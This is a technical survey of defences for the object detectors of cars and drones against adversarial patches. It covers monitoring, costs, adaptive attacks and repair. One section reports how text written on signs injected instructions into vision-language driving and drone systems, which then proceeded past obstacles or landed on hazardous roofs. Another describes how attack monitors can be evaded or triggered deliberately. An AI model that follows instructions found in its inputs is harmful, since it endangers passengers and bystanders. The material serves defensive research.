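The 63 test images are a very small sample from the same fixed camera as the training images, so they give little evidence of how ARMOR would perform on another street. A second test is more relevant to drones because it used 541 images from a drone moving over a crowded car park. Against a defence-aware patch, ARMOR's average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.43 after ordinary training. On clean images, ARMOR scored slightly lower, at 0.90 compared with 0.94.

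ARMOR also worked with a detector small enough for a modest onboard computer. The smallest YOLO v11 model takes up 5 megabytes, compared with 241 for the YOLO v3 model in the main test. Against a patch designed for the larger model, the small one scored 0.68 with ARMOR and 0.55 with ordinary training. This test did not include a defence-aware patch.

Motion blur could be a serious weakness for ARMOR on a drone. When the team filmed moving toy cars without patches, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinarily trained detector. With printed patches, ARMOR was ahead again, at 0.59 compared with 0.23. A drone's images also blur when it turns quickly or shakes in the wind, so ARMOR could make it miss more cars when nobody is attacking it.

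No study seems to have compared all three families of defence on a drone. The ARMOR tests cover training and pre-processing on aerial images, but include no ensemble or timings. PatchBlock ran on boards suitable for drones, but not on aerial images, and AdROD ran on a Jetson with road scenes.

### Moving the defence to the ground

A drone can avoid the weight of extra computers by sending its images to a computer on the ground, which could run a large ensemble or a diffusion model. But uncompressed 1080p video at 20 frames a second needs about 1 gigabit per second, so most drones have to compress it. Strong compression can erase small objects, just as a filter can.

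The radio link to the ground adds delay, and a drone that loses the connection has only its onboard defences. A drone inspecting a roof can hover while it waits for an answer, and one preparing to land can climb and try again. A drone following a cyclist has much less time, so it needs an onboard detector that can resist attacks on its own.

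## Can an expensive defence run only when an attack is suspected?

An always-on ensemble uses nearly all its computing time on frames that nobody has attacked. A two-mode design avoids most of that work by using a lightweight monitor to check every frame for signs of an attack and running the full defence only after the monitor raises an alarm. This greatly reduces computation during ordinary driving, but the full defence is no faster once it starts.

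### Average cost and worst case

Suppose a frame costs c₀ without an alarm and c₁ with one, and the share of frames with an alarm is q. The average cost per frame is then

c₀ + q · (c₁ − c₀)

The share q includes both correct and false alarms:

q = a·d + (1 − a)·f

Here a is the share of frames under attack, d the share of attacked frames that raise an alarm, f the share of clean frames that raise a false alarm, and q the share of all frames that raise an alarm. Most vehicles will rarely meet an attack, so a is close to zero and q is almost equal to f. The everyday processing load therefore depends mainly on false alarms. AdROD-II, the on-demand version of the ensemble by Wu and colleagues, takes 1.03λ per frame when idle and up to 13.13λ after an alarm. It would average 1.15λ with false alarms on 1% of frames, and 3.45λ with false alarms on 20%.

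A frame in which the car has to find a hidden stop sign must meet the deadline, however low the average computing time is. The vehicle therefore needs a computer fast enough for c₁, even if it rarely uses the full speed. A two-mode design saves energy and frees computing time for other programs, but it saves little or no hardware.

The difference matters most on a drone. In the earlier example, carrying and running four boards for ten detectors cut the flight from 28 to 18 minutes. If three boards were switched off until there is an alarm, the drone would still have to lift them but could fly for about 21 minutes, assuming that idle boards draw no power.

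### How AdROD-II notices an attack

In the outdoor test described earlier, the patch took effect only after the ordinary detector had already found the stop sign. AdROD-II looks for the sudden loss that follows:

1. The ordinary detector processes each frame, and a Kalman filter follows every object it finds. The filter estimates the position and size of the object's box and how fast each is changing, then predicts the box in the next frame.
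2. If an object disappears, the software checks whether its box had been shrinking, as it usually does when an object moves away or passes behind something. If the box had not been shrinking, the software puts the object on a watch list.
3. The filter keeps predicting where the watched object should be. If the detector finds the object there again before it has missed it three times in a row, the software treats the loss as an ordinary error.
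4. After three misses in a row, the software generates one ensemble member and runs it. It keeps only detections that match the predicted position of a watched object. If any watched object is still missing, it generates another member, up to a limit of ten.
5. The software stops running members for that frame once it has recovered every watched object. If the ensemble keeps failing over many frames, the software issues a warning and switches it off.

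In one outdoor run, the patch began to hide the sign in frame 126, but the ensemble did not start until frame 128, so the car was unprotected for two frames.

A shorter wait would save those frames but cause more false alarms. On the private road, the attack success rate was 0.033 with a wait of one frame, 0.058 with three and 0.079 with five, compared with 0.025 for the always-on version. But with a one-frame wait, the ensemble started almost every time the detector briefly missed an object.

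The gap between the two versions was larger in one of the tests on another team's vehicle, where the attack success rate was 0.344 against AdROD-II and 0.219 against the always-on version. If that sample had only 32 frames, as the rates suggest, the gap was four frames, and the wait could explain about half of it.

### The cost after an alarm

With k members running, AdROD-II takes

(1.21k + 1.03) λ

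Each member takes slightly longer than in the always-on version because it runs the complete detector, including NMS. The ordinary detector takes 1λ and the monitor 0.03λ. Wu and colleagues' frame rates for the two versions on the Jetson AGX Xavier imply a λ of about 14.1 ms, which the table uses, although they measured 15 ms for the undefended detector.

| Members that run | Cost | Time per frame |
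|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03λ | 15 ms |
| 1 | 2.24λ | 32 ms |
| 3 | 4.66λ | 66 ms |
| 5 | 7.08λ | 100 ms |
| 10 | 13.13λ | 185 ms |

Under attack, AdROD-II averaged 5.08λ, or 13.9 frames a second. According to the formula, it ran between three and four members on a typical frame. Wu and colleagues conclude that it meets the common 100 ms deadline, and its average time is 28 ms below that limit. But it takes 185 ms with ten members, and with five it takes the full 100 ms, leaving no time for tracking and planning, which must finish within the same deadline.

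All ten members run whenever at least one watched object stays missing. This happens when a patch is strong enough to fool the whole ensemble. It also happens after some false alarms, when the ordinary detector reports an object that isn't there and then loses it. No member can recover an object that never existed, so all ten run even if the software has already recovered every real object. Wu and colleagues give the average time but not how often a frame needed all ten members.

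### Stopping at a simulated sign

Wu and colleagues used OpenCDA, a driving system connected to the CARLA simulator, to test whether the delay matters on the road. A car approached a patched stop sign at a constant speed between 20 and 40 km/h. It confirmed the sign and began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, including two in a row. The team counted a missed stop if the car never confirmed the sign.

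Neither version of AdROD missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h, while the undefended car did worse as its speed rose. At 40 km/h, only AdROD-II missed any stops, and it did so occasionally. Between 20 and 35 km/h, AdROD-II left slightly more room before the stop line than the always-on version because, once it had started, it followed the sign precisely. At 40 km/h, the always-on version left more room.

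The wait matters more at higher speeds because the car has fewer usable frames. Suppose the sign first becomes detectable 20 m from the stop line and the car brakes at 6 m/s². The table shows how much time the car has before it must brake and how many frames it can process in that time.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time before braking | Frames at 20 a second | Frames at 5 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
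| 20 km/h | 2.6 m | 3.1 s | 62 | 15 |
| 30 km/h | 5.8 m | 1.7 s | 34 | 8 |
| 40 km/h | 10.3 m | 0.9 s | 17 | 4 |

The always-on version can confirm the sign in three frames. AdROD-II needs at least five, because it has to detect the sign once to begin a track, then lose it for two frames before the ensemble recovers it in the next two. It needs more if the ordinary detector takes longer to first detect the sign. In this example, five frames are too many only at 40 km/h and five frames a second.

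The simulator results follow the same pattern. When Wu and colleagues lowered the rate at which the car updated its detections, both AdROD-II and the always-on version still stopped almost every time at 20 to 30 km/h. At 40 km/h and 5 to 10 updates a second, AdROD-II missed more stops, while the always-on version still missed none.

This second test is fairer for the always-on version. The main simulation gave both versions 20 updates a second, but the always-on version runs at only 5.4 on the Jetson. The second test takes this low update rate into account, although Wu and colleagues don't mention delaying each result by the 185 ms needed to compute it. At 40 km/h, the car would travel about 2 m in that time.

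### Comparing a frame with the recent past

A monitor can also check the detector's whole output instead of individual objects. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) proposes ADAV, which compares the current output with the one from half a second earlier. If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV finds the pixels that contributed most to it, covers them with a neutral colour and runs the detector again.

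Mu tested ADAV on dashcam videos, using a small YOLO v5 detector on an Nvidia T4, a data-centre GPU. The detector processed 63 frames a second without a defence, 56 with ADAV on clean video, and 20 with ADAV under attack. ADAV raised detection accuracy (mAP50) under attack from 0.22 to 0.36 and lowered it on clean video from 0.46 to 0.44. LGS, the filter that darkens areas with sharp edges, scored 0.30 under attack and 0.38 on clean video.

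The monitor caught 95% of frames with a large patch but only 52% of those with a small one. Mu's accuracy and precision figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 19% on clean frames. This rate seems inconsistent with the small loss of speed on clean video, unless false alarms took much less time to process than real ones. Mu notes that the second stage may find nothing suspicious in a clean image and leave it unchanged.

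Real patches may be harder for ADAV to detect than the ones in this test. Mu inserted each patch into the video suddenly, whereas a patch on a real sign starts small and grows as the car approaches. If the monitor misses it at first, ADAV stores the affected output as a clean reference. Half a second later, it compares the output under a stronger attack with a reference that already lacks some objects, so the difference may stay below the threshold.

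### Meeting deadlines during the switch

Switching modes can cause a missed deadline even if each mode meets its deadlines on its own. Suppose a computer has 100 ms for each frame. The fast detector takes 15 ms, a robust one takes 60 ms and all other tasks take 35 ms. The total is 50 ms in normal mode and 95 ms in robust mode. But on the frame that raises the alarm, the computer runs the robust detector after the fast one. The total is then 110 ms, so the computer misses the deadline on the first frame of the attack.

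*ARES* (2025) treats this as a scheduling problem. It adapts the mixed-criticality design used in fields such as avionics, where important tasks keep their guarantees when the computer is overloaded. ARES normally runs a fast detector and switches to a certifiably robust one when it detects an attack. A transition manager records when the attack occurred and handles the tasks running at that moment. ARES also includes a method for choosing the best task priorities and a schedulability analysis, which checks whether every task will meet its deadline before the vehicle is driven.

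ARES processed up to 8.9 times as many frames per second as the baseline, presumably the robust detector running all the time. This kind of speed-up depends heavily on how often the alarm sounds. If the robust detector takes ten times as long per frame as the fast one, a two-mode system is 9.2 times faster than the robust detector alone when 1% of frames trigger the alarm, and 5.3 times faster when 10% do.

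The scheduling result is more relevant to safety. ARES improved the acceptance ratio by 40.8 to 62.9% on randomly generated task sets. This ratio is the share of task sets for which the analysis can guarantee every deadline. The guarantee depends on the time limits the designer enters for each task, and proven limits are rare for neural networks. It also does not cover whether the monitor will notice the attack.

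### A very fast alarm

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor for end-to-end driving systems, in which a network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. These systems don't necessarily produce bounding boxes around objects that a monitor could track, so AD² examines the camera images. It takes the current and previous frames from three cameras with overlapping views, and a small network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One transformer then checks whether the three views agree, and another checks whether the current and previous frames are consistent.

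AD² took 0.16 ms on a Quadro RTX 5000, a workstation GPU, and would take about 3 ms on a computer 20 times slower. On 4,450 test samples from the CARLA simulator, it identified every clean frame and every attack correctly. CyberDet, a larger network, took 0.26 ms and was 98.1% accurate.

The perfect score covers three attacks, and AD² had trained on all of them. One uses sound waves to disturb the camera's stabiliser and blur the picture, another uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured stripes, and the third digitally adds faint noise that creates ghost objects, so none uses a printed patch. The test route differed from the training route, but both were in the same simulator.

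A detector with a perfect test result could still raise many false alarms on the road. The test contained 1,780 clean samples, and finding no false alarms among them is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At 20 frames a second, a rate of 0.17% would mean one false alarm about every 30 seconds.

AD² can respond to a single bad frame, which helps against intermittent attacks. Sahu and colleagues blurred one frame in eleven, about twice a second, and the Transfuser agent's driving score fell from 100 to 36 on the test route. A monitor that needs three bad frames in a row to trigger would never react to such an attack.

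### Evading the monitor

An attacker who knows about the monitor can try to hide an object without triggering the alarm. AdROD-II cannot flag a sign that the detector has never found, because the sign never had a track that could be lost. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest running the ensemble periodically as a fallback. Running all ten members on every tenth frame would raise the average computation per frame from 1.03λ to about 2.2λ, and a hidden sign could still go undetected for up to half a second at 20 frames a second.

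A slow attack may also get through. AdROD-II treats a shrinking box as a sign that an object is moving away, and the umbrella pattern in *FlyTrap* makes a tracker's box shrink. Xie and colleagues also optimised this attack against several models and a series of simulated frames together to bypass defences that check results for consistency.

An attack could repeatedly hide the sign for two frames and then let the detector find it for one. This would never cause three misses in a row, and the car wouldn't stop, because the stopping rule in the OpenCDA tests requires two detections in a row. A printed patch can't produce such a regular pattern, but a projector synchronised with the camera might.

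Keeping the monitor secret gives limited protection. *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on a patch detector, tested an attack designed to evade that detector and found that the attack also evaded several others. One of these was a version of Jedi, whose detection rate fell well below the rate its designers had reported against attackers who knew about Jedi.

Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about AD². They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background interference would disturb. Their argument is plausible for the two attacks on camera hardware, but not for the digital attack, where the attacker can calculate each pixel.

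A fair test has to use an attack that takes the monitor into account. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a two-mode defence for speech recordings this way. At each step, the attack runs the whole defence several times, including the decision whether to purify, and averages the results. There are no published results from a comparable test of the monitor in any of the two-mode vehicle defences described here.

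### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker can also trigger the slower mode deliberately to delay the vehicle's perception. Against AdROD-II, this might not require an adversarial pattern. A roadside screen could show a stop sign and then switch it off. The detector would abruptly lose the sign, and the ensemble would run all ten members on every frame until the software ended this mode. The frame rate would fall from about 69 to 5 a second, and each result would arrive 170 ms later. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.4 m in that time. Wu and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

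Similar attacks already work on other adaptive systems. *A Panda?* (2020) examined image classifiers that save time by stopping early on easy pictures. Small changes to the images removed 90 to 100% of the saving and made the classifiers 1.5 to 5 times slower in a typical deployment on small connected devices. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacker needed only about 2 ms of computing per image. Delay alone can be dangerous. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite SlowTrack, a latency attack on camera-based driving systems that raised the crash rate to 95%.

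Limiting the number of ensemble members reduces the delay. With at most four members, AdROD-II would take about 83 ms per frame, but it would stop sooner on the patches that are hardest to defeat. Ignoring repeated alarms would also save time, but an attacker could trigger a few false alarms and then hide a real sign while the ensemble was off.

Another option is to switch to a simpler fallback after an alarm. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a monitor that replaces an untrustworthy neural network with a simpler, safer controller. The paper reports tests on a pendulum and a small rover. *DetectorGuard* (2021) raises an alarm and stops reporting objects, so a car can return control to its driver. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe parking manoeuvre as future work.

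A simple fallback is easier to fit within the deadline, but each false alarm interrupts the journey, and an attacker who can trigger the monitor can stop the car. A milder response is to slow down while the compute-heavy defence runs. In the stop-sign example, a car that had already slowed from 40 to 20 km/h would have 3.1 seconds instead of 0.9 to find the next sign.

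## How well does each defence cope with a new attack?

A defence may withstand an attack that its designers never saw. If it fails, the developer has to repair it, and each vehicle stays exposed until it receives the repair. Researchers have often tested how well defences resist new attacks, but have rarely measured how long a repair takes.

### How hidden gradients make a defence look strong

Most strong attacks, including PGD, use the gradient to decide how to change each pixel. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the network any more robust. Researchers call this gradient masking.

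Bit-depth reduction is a simple example. Suppose the filter rounds brightness to 8 levels, so all values from 96 to 127 give the same output. Raising or lowering a pixel value of 100 by 1 doesn't change the filter's output, so the gradient is zero. PGD therefore leaves the pixel at 100 and the attack fails. But the network behind the filter is as vulnerable as before. Lowering the pixel by 8 would move it to the next level down, and the attacker only needs another way to learn that a darker pixel would help.

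*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced BPDA, an attack that works on defences that filter the image before it reaches the network. BPDA runs the filter normally to get the network's answer, but calculates the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. This makes each step slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors usually matter little.

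Random defences hide the gradient in another way, because each calculation uses a different random draw. The attacker can average over n draws:

∇E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f_rᵢ(x)

Here f_r is the network with random draw r. Suppose the useful part of a pixel's gradient is 1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging 100 draws instead of using one cuts the chance of getting the wrong direction from 42% to about 2%.

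Purification can hide gradients because it runs a large network many times in a row, and the gradient may shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to be useful. An attacker can avoid calculating a gradient through the purifier by searching only among images that the purifier would return unchanged.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven hid their gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for a defence that randomly resized images and to 9% for a purifier.

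The other two defences used adversarial training. The network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on small photographs, close to the figure its designers reported. Adversarial training makes the network's answers harder to change and leaves the gradient usable, so a strong attack is less likely to uncover a hidden weakness.

By 2020, most papers on new defences included adaptive attacks, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known techniques to defeat all thirteen defences they studied, including ADP, one of the ensemble training methods described earlier. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues also found that adding another defence to adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial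 training alone, because the attack used during training was too weak.

A more recent ensemble failed in much the same way. It combines predictions from several layers of one network, which receives noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested this defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They started with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and then built a stronger attack step by step. The table shows accuracy on 100 images from each of two collections of small photographs, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps.

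| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, designed on a version with a simpler voting rule | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

After AutoAttack, the largest further drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from an attack designed with a plain average in place of the ensemble's voting rule. The voting rule hid the gradient, but images designed against the simpler version also fooled the complete defence. AdROD's selection and merging rules might hide gradients too, so a thorough test should include an attack designed with those rules removed.

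Purification has also lost much of its reported robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) traces the figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's designers reported 70.64% accuracy under attack. A later team calculated the full gradients, averaged them over random draws and found about 46.84%. Accuracy was 16.8% in another evaluation that controlled the randomness. For a vehicle that keeps its random numbers secret, 46.84% is probably the fairer estimate, because someone who prints a patch can't know those random numbers in advance.

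An attacker can also use patterns that a purifier tends to preserve. DiffBreak spreads coarse changes across the image and keeps it looking similar to the original, without the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced two diffusion purifiers to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The test used only 64 images, and the paper proposes a rival purifier. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that purification works poorly against patches, whose shapes are also coarse.

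Some pre-processing defences cope better with new attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested image compressors as defences for classifiers. The protection from one compressor, Hyperprior, collapsed when attackers used a second network to approximate its gradient. With two compressors designed to produce realistic images, the classifiers lost little accuracy under the same kind of attack. Compression can therefore do more than hide gradients, but a developer has to test each compressor separately.

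### What a fair test requires

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- An attack that may change pixels without limit still fails on some images.
- Random changes succeed where the optimised attack fails.
- A larger limit on the changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

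Each sign means that an attack with an advantage did no better than one without it, so evaluators need to improve the attack before drawing conclusions about the defence. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide their gradients without showing all these signs, particularly defences that add random noise inside the network.

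A tester should also run the attack for longer and check whether accuracy keeps falling. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) did this for purifiers that protect web-browsing software. Extra steps and a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and another's by 15, though the exact drops are uncertain because the test used only 20 web pages. In a second check, the attack could change each pixel by up to 128 levels, enough to turn the whole image grey. The two purifiers still scored 30% and 35%, so unless guessing would score as well, the attack had missed changes that would have lowered accuracy further.

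Zhang and colleagues tested whether the attack used in the defence's original evaluation could find adversarial examples that were known to exist. They retrained the last layer of the network so that every test image had an adversarial example within the allowed limit. The attack found only 60% of them, so its failures against the unmodified defence were weak evidence of robustness.

Attack code can contain errors too. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' study allowed changes up to ten times the limit. One of the defence's designers found the mistake. The team corrected its results and now recommends saving the attacked images and using a separate program to check them against the limit and the original defence.

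When defences are compared on a vehicle, the attacker should have the same computing time and knowledge against each defence and should design a new attack for each one. The PBCAT study is the only earlier comparison between families of defence that designed new attacks for each defence, and it included no ensemble. A full test could therefore change the rankings.

### Patterns that a filter has never seen

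A filter trained to find patches can also fail when a new pattern looks unlike its training examples. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch finders on a large, varied collection of patches, then tested them on two types not in that collection. The table gives the detection score (AP50, in per cent) for people wearing those two types.

| Patch finder | AdvCloak, before | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before | AdvTshirt, after |
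|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

Training a filter on a varied set can therefore protect against some attacks that were not in that set. The benefit depends on the filter, since Ad-YOLO still missed most people with the AdvCloak patch. Both patches are established designs, and an attacker who studied the retrained filter could probably find a pattern that works better.

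Natural-looking patches were harder to remove. Against one type made by an image generator, SAC left the detection score at 73.5, the same as with no defence. A purifier called DIFFender lowered it to 67.5. These patches also did less damage than most others, because having to look natural limits what the attacker can print.

Certified masking holds whatever the pattern, so it needs an update only if a patch is larger than the developer assumed.

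### From a new attack to a repaired fleet

The developer first has to notice the attack. A patch that hides a stop sign may leave no obvious trace, because the car records a road without a sign. A lidar sensor, a driver who brakes or a map that lists the sign can reveal the mistake. The developer then collects examples, changes the defence, checks that the change has made nothing else worse, gets any approval needed and distributes the update.

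A developer may need only a few photographs of a new patch to start retraining the detector. The developer can paste the pattern onto thousands of training images in different sizes and lighting, but the detector may then learn to resist only that pattern. Designing variants takes longer. Bayer and colleagues needed three and a half hours per patch, and at that rate 100 variants would take about 44 hours split across eight desktop GPUs.

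How much the developer has to change varies between the defences.

| Defence | What the developer changes | What could get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | All the detector's weights | Detection of any object, in any conditions |
| Fixed filter | A threshold or rule | Clean frames that resemble the attack |
| Trained patch finder | The patch finder's weights | Clean frames in which it masks real objects |
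| Certified masking | The size and number of masks | Running time and detection of small objects |
| Fixed ensemble | One or more members | The combined answer and its running time |
| AdROD | The weights of the generator | All the detectors it creates |

Changing a threshold takes minutes, whereas PBCAT needed 44 hours on eight GPUs to train one detector. AdROD's generator took about 10 hours to train. Because it trains only on clean images, retraining it in the same way after a new patch defeats it would probably produce a generator with the same weakness. The developer would have to change something else, such as how the software scrambles the image.

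Replacing one member of a fixed ensemble may be enough to counter a new attack, depending on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs. Suppose a new patch hides a sign from all three detectors in an ensemble, and the developer replaces one with a detector that resists the patch. If the ensemble accepts an object that any member reports, it will detect the sign again. Under a majority vote, the other two detectors still outvote the new one, so the developer has to replace a second.

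A larger patch can make certified masking much slower. In the earlier example, a simple grid used 49 masks of 64 × 64 pixels to cover a 32 × 32 patch in a 224 × 224 image, although 36 are enough with the widest possible spacing. For a 48 × 48 patch, masks of the same size would have to overlap more, and the minimum would rise to 121. Masks of 88 × 88 would reduce the minimum to 25, but each would hide more of the scene.

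Testing a change can take longer than making it. If a new version makes no serious mistakes in n independent scenes, the true rate of such mistakes is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 independent scenes with no serious mistakes. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and don't count as independent scenes, so 25 minutes of video at 20 frames a second isn't enough, even though it contains 30,000 frames. Retraining a whole detector requires the widest range of tests, because the new weights can change how it handles objects that have nothing to do with the attack.

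The fastest repair may be made outside the vehicle. A road crew can remove a sticker within hours, and an operator can add a hidden stop sign to the fleet's map or slow the vehicles down near it. These measures protect only one location, but they give the developer time to prepare a more general update.

### Learning a new attack without forgetting old ones

Repeated updates can make a network lose its resistance to older attacks, as Bayer and colleagues found in their cycle of patches and retraining. Training on new examples adjusts the weights to reduce the current loss, and nothing preserves what the network learned before.

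In continual adversarial training, the developer stores examples of earlier attacks and mixes them with the new ones. If the total training time stays the same, each attack then gets a smaller share of it. Ten equally represented attacks would get a tenth each. The developer can train for longer or use a larger network, but a larger network also takes longer to run on the road.

A separate filter avoids part of this problem because the developer can leave the detector's weights unchanged. But retraining a patch finder on new patches can still make it worse at finding older ones, and each new fixed filter adds processing time to every frame. An ensemble can keep its old members and add a new one, but each addition also makes it slower.

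### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

Two United Nations regulations affect how quickly a car maker can release a repair. They apply to road vehicles in the European Union, Japan and other places that have adopted them, but not to drones.

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cyber risks from development until after the vehicle is on the road. The manufacturer has to monitor attacks and new weaknesses, respond within a reasonable time and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Its vehicles must also provide data that investigators can use to analyse an attack. The regulation doesn't set a specific deadline for repairs.

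UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must track which software version each vehicle has, protect updates from tampering and check whether a change affects any approved system. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or to a safe state. An update that changes approved characteristics may need a new or extended approval before release.

These rules are hard to meet with a defence that retrains itself in the car. Each vehicle would soon have different weights, so a test of one would be weak evidence about the others, and the recorded version would no longer match the software in use. An attacker could also show the car misleading examples until it learned to ignore a real object. It is safer to collect examples from the fleet, retrain in a data centre and release one tested version to all the vehicles.

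AdROD also creates new detectors while the car is driving. However, its generator and the range of its random numbers stay fixed, so a manufacturer could test many samples from that range before release. The same applies to a filter whose threshold can change only between two tested limits.

### Signs that give instructions

Some driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in words. An attacker can write an instruction on a sign for the model to follow. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested this attack on three tasks in *CHAI* (2025). Their program searched for effective wording and colours by querying the model, without access to its weights.

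DriveLM, one of the systems, answers questions about the car's camera images before it chooses an action. The attack succeeded in 81.8% of tests when DriveLM used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The next table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's aim, with and without a sign, on images that the team hadn't used to design the signs. InternVL is a smaller open model.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
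|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action in DriveLM | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Identifying a police car from a drone | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's preferred answer even without a sign, so in DriveLM the attack raised the rate of that answer by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. However, better reading alone won't prevent these attacks.

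The attack also worked with printed signs in front of a small robotic car. When an obstacle blocked the way, GPT-4o gave the unsafe command to proceed in 4% of tests without a sign and in 88% to 93% with one. In one case, its explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. In a drone simulator, a sign led the drone to land on a hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

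The three families of defence have little to correct here, because the letters are real and the model reads them accurately. A purifier that preserves road signs would also preserve the attacker's sign, and several models in an ensemble might all read the same instruction. A filter that removed all text would also make the car miss temporary signs and the boards that road workers hold up. Requiring a digital signature would only work where the vehicle has been told in advance who may give it instructions.

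Burbano and colleagues argue that the system must assess whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation, but they didn't test a defence. A separate safety check could help in some cases. For instance, radar that can trigger the brakes without the main computer would still stop a car before a solid obstacle, whatever instruction the model read from a sign.

### Stripes that distort distance

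A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing two pictures taken from slightly different positions. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the shift of an object between the pictures, its distance is

Z = f·B / d

If two cameras are 12 cm apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels, an object 10 m away shifts by 8.4 pixels between their pictures. The software finds this shift by looking for the same detail in both pictures. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a shift of 4.4 or 12.4 pixels matches almost as well, so the software could place the object 19 m or 7 m away.

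In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this weakness with simple repeating patterns. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, an obstacle appeared up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than it was. The weakness also affected two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combined stereo images with lidar. In a test with a real vehicle, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking. Simulations showed that the attack could also work at up to 40 km/h.

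Existing defences failed against these patterns. A defence for an object detector probably wouldn't help, because the detector can identify the obstacle correctly while the stereo system misjudges its distance. An ensemble of detectors would agree on what the object is, and a monitor such as AdROD-II would have no lost object to flag. Adversarial training can't change a matching algorithm that has no trained weights.

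Bhupathiraju and colleagues therefore changed the depth calculation so that it uses the similarity scores of possible matches to detect and suppress false depths. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker. The repair could also make ordinary driving safer.

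Adding a second camera or more training data doesn't reliably solve such problems. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) studied an attack in which scratches on a camera's glass cover change its depth estimates. Placing a scratched cover over one camera of a stereo pair distorted the combined result, even though the other camera's view was clear. Training depth networks on scratched images also failed to stop attackers who designed new scratches for the retrained network.

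## What can each defence tell a human operator?

When a defence fails, the operator may still be able to prevent an accident, but only if the warning comes early enough. Anyone who later investigates the failure needs much more detail than a driver could use on the road.

### Who needs to know, and how soon

At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.3 m during a safety driver's typical reaction time of 0.96 seconds, mentioned earlier, and then needs 16.1 m to brake. An alarm has to sound at least 29.4 m before the hazard for the driver to stop in time. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the car has to brake by itself.

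A remote assistant works from a control room, usually helping a vehicle after it has slowed or stopped because of something it can't resolve. A drone pilot may be watching a video feed from kilometres away and has to decide whether to let the software continue.

| Person | Time available | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | About a second | A clear signal to brake or take over |
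| Drone pilot | A few seconds | Which function is unreliable, such as tracking or landing |
| Remote assistant | Seconds to minutes, once the vehicle is safe | The original frame with the doubtful object marked |
| Investigator | Days to months | Original frames, every model's output and the software version |

These people need different combinations of alarms, explanations and records. An alarm signals that something may be wrong. An explanation links the alarm to evidence a person can check, such as a marked region of the image. A record keeps enough data to repeat the calculation later. A defence may provide only one of these. AD², for example, is an alarm that can name the type of attack, but the name doesn't show which object the attack affected.

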